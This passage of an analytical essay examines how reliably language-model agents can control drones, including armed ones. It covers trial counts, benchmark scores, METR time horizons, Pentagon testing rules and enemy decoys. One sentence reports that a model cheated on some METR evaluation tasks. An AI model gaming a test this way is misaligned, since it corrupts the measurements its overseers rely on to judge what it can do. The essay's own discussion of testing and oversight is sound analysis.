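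About 60% of the runs that diverged did so within the first two steps. Yagubyan suggests that a monitor could catch most divergence by comparing only those steps with a reference run. But even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls, so there were few later steps at which runs could diverge. On a 50-step mission, I expect the first two steps would account for a far smaller share of divergence.

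Consistent agents were also more often right. Combinations of model and task with similar call orders across runs were correct 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the rest. A tester could therefore use disagreement between runs as a warning sign without knowing the right answer, although this would not catch an agent that surveyed the same wrong field ten times.

Other experiments held the temperature at 0. In *ContractBench* (2026), which tested 25 models with a simulated clock, 86.6% of model-task combinations gave the same result on every run. The disagreements were concentrated in a small set of tasks that depended on timing, which are common in drone missions. In *MemCode* (2026), GPT-4o-mini answered the same 1,540 questions six times, and its best and worst runs differed by only 13 correct answers.

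An agent's average success rate can be steady across test runs even when the tasks are long. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports that across three complete test runs, the average success rate had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6. This stability is useful for ranking models but is little help in predicting whether a particular mission will succeed. If an agent's success on each of 1,000 missions depended on a coin toss, its average would have a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points across test runs, yet about half of the individual results would change from one run to the next.

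Runs can also differ in whether they finish. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that tested a car's infotainment system. Of six tests repeated five times each, three always had the same outcome. Most of the variation came from runs that stopped with an error, while runs that reached a verdict agreed with one another. Such an error is more serious on a drone than in a touchscreen test, which can be restarted, because the drone is still in the air when its agent stops.

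### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers often report the share of tasks that a model completes at least once in $k$ tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, that share is $1-(1-p)^k$. The chance that all $k$ tries succeed is $p^k$. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries, but it will succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time.

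The first measure suits a programmer who can discard four bad drafts and keep a good one. The second is usually the relevant one for a vehicle operator, because a bad flight can't be undone. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and scheduling problems, reports both measures for three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Both formulas assume that every mission is equally hard. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The table compares an agent like that with two simpler ones, assuming that it succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results.

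| Agent | One try | At least once in five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 50% on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| One third always, one third never, one third half the time | 50% | 66% | 34% |

The last two agents score the same on a single try, but an operator can avoid many of the last agent's failures, as with the drone that failed only in strong wind.

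Real results show the same mixture. Khanal and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail customer-service tasks on a single try and 25% on all eight tries. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have completed only 2% of them on all eight tries.

Rabanser and colleagues scored how consistently agents succeed or fail when they repeat a task. They took the success rate $p$ on each task over repeated runs, calculated $(2p-1)^2$, and averaged over the tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They combined this score with measures of how similar the runs were, how well agents coped with faults and rephrased requests, and how well agents judged their own chances of success. Across 15 models released over two years,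 this combined measure of reliability improved much less than accuracy.

Harmful actions were left out of the combined score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically 1% of the time could still have a high average. A requirement for an armed drone should likewise set separate limits on failed missions and wrong strikes.

### How many trials a requirement needs

The ranges quoted earlier for the drone trials and the Fury demonstration are Wilson intervals. When all $n$ trials succeed, the lower end of the 95% interval is

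$$\frac{n}{n+3.84}$$

Five successes out of five therefore give a range of about 57% to 100%.

A commander is more likely to start from a requirement. Suppose 99% of missions must succeed, and each mission has 50 steps that nobody can correct. By the simple formula for chains of steps, each step must be right 99.98% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at rate $R$ or better, testers need enough trials that a worse system would get through all of them less than 5% of the time:

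$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln R}$$

| Required success rate | Trials with no failures | Trials with at most one failure | Flying time with no failures, at ten minutes a flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 5 hours |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 10 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 50 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 499 hours |

(The Wilson formula would ask for 381 trials at 99%, because it also allows for error in the other direction.)

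A system that only just meets the requirement, with a true success rate of exactly 99%, has a 5% chance of passing this test by completing 299 trials without a failure. Even a system with a 99.9% success rate would pass only 74% of the time. A developer who wants to pass therefore has to build a system considerably better than the requirement, or persuade the testers to run more trials and allow some failures.

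Testing single steps does not avoid this problem. Showing that a step is right 99.98% of the time takes about 14,900 steps without an error, about as many as in 299 missions of 50 steps each. Testers must also assume that steps go wrong independently, which the experiments on long chains gave good reason to doubt.

As reliability standards rise, they soon exceed what test flights can demonstrate. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To demonstrate that through test flights alone, one aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without such an error. Regulators also have to examine how the software works, which is much easier because they require flight-critical software to behave deterministically. Nobody can yet examine a large language model that way.

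### Perfect scores on simulated drone missions

*α³-Bench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) tested language models as drone controllers. Each model produced conversations of 8 to 12 turns in which a drone agent and a simulated supervisor carry out a mission over a mobile network whose quality changes. In the January 2026 results, 13 of the 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored a perfect 1.000 for completing the mission.

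Each model was given 50 missions. Even 50 successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 93%, and at that rate an agent would complete ten such missions in a row only 48% of the time. Each model would have needed about 300 missions without a failure to support a claim of 99%.

The perfect scores also appear to leave out missions for which a model never produced a valid answer. Ferrag and colleagues also report an overall score, which deducts for those missions and for answers that took more than one attempt. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's overall score was 0.174. It would have scored about 0.95 on its valid missions alone, so the deductions removed more than four-fifths. Each mission allowed at most three attempts, so retries alone can't explain a drop that large. The benchmark's formula implies that at least a quarter of the model's missions ended without a valid answer.

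Most of these failures were probably formatting errors, and a better harness might fix many of them. On a real drone, though, a badly formatted answer would leave the vehicle without a command. The benchmark also gave the model stricter instructions after each invalid attempt, while the simulated drone waited.

The missions were easier for the models than real flights would be. The tool replies were synthetic, and Ferrag and colleagues measured the time from a request to a complete mission, which suggests that a model wrote the whole conversation at once. If so, an early mistake could not put the drone in the wrong place and change the telemetry the model received later. The perfect scores are therefore good evidence that models can describe a sensible drone mission, but they reveal little about how often the models would complete one.

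### What a time horizon can tell an operator

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to express reliability in terms of task length. METR runs a model six times on each of its software tasks, then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time a skilled person needs. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve gives those success rates. A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the agent can do, not how long it can work unattended, and agents usually finish faster than people.

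GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). A user who wanted it to succeed four times in five instead of one in two therefore had to choose tasks less than a fifth as long. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. If mistakes in the test made 1% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 99%.

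Horizons have since grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

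The next month, METR could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. In the full title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

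The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) attributes more uncertainty to the choice of tasks than to the choice of statistical method.

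The same proportional increase in human task time does not always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Results on real work can be much lower than test scores suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google report for internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which used another index of model ability, and from internal tasks that nobody could have completed. But METR reports that agents do worse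 on messier tasks, so some of the gap is probably real.

All of these figures come from office and laboratory computers. They show that models are rapidly becoming able to do longer tasks, and a drone agent built on a newer model will probably be better too. But they give no way to convert a 12-hour time horizon on software tasks into the number of minutes an agent can reliably fly a drone over a village.

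### What the Pentagon requires before a weapon enters service

The Pentagon's policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The version issued in January 2023 requires testers to verify the hardware and software and then test the whole system in realistic conditions. The weapon has to work as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. It also has to complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or ask the operator. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't cover the square survey.

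Any change to the system after operational testing requires new tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers also have to look for and test any new operating states, meaning modes such as "searching" or "tracking". A conventional weapon has a list of its states and the permitted moves between them, but a language-model agent has no such list because its next action depends on everything in its context window. A new model version, a reworded standing instruction or one more tool description could change its behavior almost anywhere.

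The directive does not set a success rate or a number of trials. If testers chose 99% and repeated the full test after every change, each change would require 299 flights, or about 50 hours of flying. A supplier that updated its model every month would need about 600 hours a year. Testers could save time by rechecking only the part that changed, but that part is hard to identify in a language model.

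The Pentagon also has fewer people to oversee such tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its operational testing office cut to 46 staff, about half the previous number. Steckler (2026) argues in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that the Pentagon should modernise its testing, not eliminate it, and should invest in test environments and in teams that try to make systems fail. Steckler, who has served as an Army aviation officer, does not oppose military AI and counts testing and oversight among the barriers that slow it down. But Steckler reasons that soldiers will not use systems they don't trust, so cutting tests to field drones faster could leave the drones unused.

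### An enemy who chooses the conditions

The trial numbers above all apply only if future missions resemble the tested ones. Missions against an enemy may not, because an enemy, unlike the weather, adapts to a drone's weaknesses.

Suppose a drone identifies the right vehicle 99% of the time in ordinary conditions and 60% of the time when there are decoys. If 1% of the test missions include decoys, its overall score is 98.6%. If the enemy then learns that decoys work and uses them on half of the missions, the score drops to 79.5%, although the drone has not changed. More trials with the original mix of missions would only have measured the 98.6% more precisely.

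Language models may make it easier for an enemy to fool a drone. If the drone uses a model that anyone can download, the enemy can test decoys on a copy thousands of times until one works. If a whole fleet runs the same model, a decoy that fools one drone will probably fool most of them. Differences between runs offer little protection, because a decoy that works 40% of the time is still worth using.

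This is why the directive's demand for adaptive adversaries is so hard to meet. Finding a weakness is very useful, but a team playing the enemy that finds none may have missed some that another team, or the same team with more time, would find.

### Can simulation supply enough trials?

Running this many trials is much easier in simulation. Two university researchers, Ramos Silva and Burke, ran more than 1,000 simulated flights. A large company could run 2,995 missions overnight on many computers at once, repeat them after every update, and make wind, jamming and blurred images far more common than they are in real life.

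Engineers can also reduce what they have to test by using one frozen version of the model, limiting it to one kind of mission in one area, and letting it choose only from a fixed list of actions. A filter enforces the movement limits and doesn't need retesting each time the model changes. Engineers then have a much smaller question to test, such as whether this model can survey farmland in daylight.

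Engineers can then check the simulator with a small number of real flights. Suppose it predicts 99% success, and three of the first 30 real flights fail. If the prediction were right, three or more failures would occur in only about one in 300 sets of 30 flights, so the engineers should stop trusting the simulator. Thirty successes would be less informative, since they are compatible with a true success rate of 89%.

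The main objection is that a simulator contains only the problems its makers thought of. For example, a mission planned in simulation would not have allowed for the heat problem on one of Ramos Silva and Burke's real drones. Simulated operators are also likely to give clearer orders than tired people do, and Yagubyan's results suggest that unclear orders make agents less consistent.

Narrowing the mission also has a drawback, because people want language models on drones to handle orders and events that nobody prepared for. If the operator may choose only among 20 tested missions, a menu would do the same job more predictably. I think the case for testing is strongest for a middle ground, in which the model interprets free wording but can start only tested missions.

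The case for relying on a measured success rate is good for a survey drone, because its conditions change slowly, most of its failures are recoverable, and its operators can keep counting successes after it enters service and ground it if the rate drops. Counting would also help with an armed drone, but each new failure in service may be a strike on the wrong vehicle. An enemy can also change tactics from one week to the next, so even an accurate record of recent successes may be out of date.
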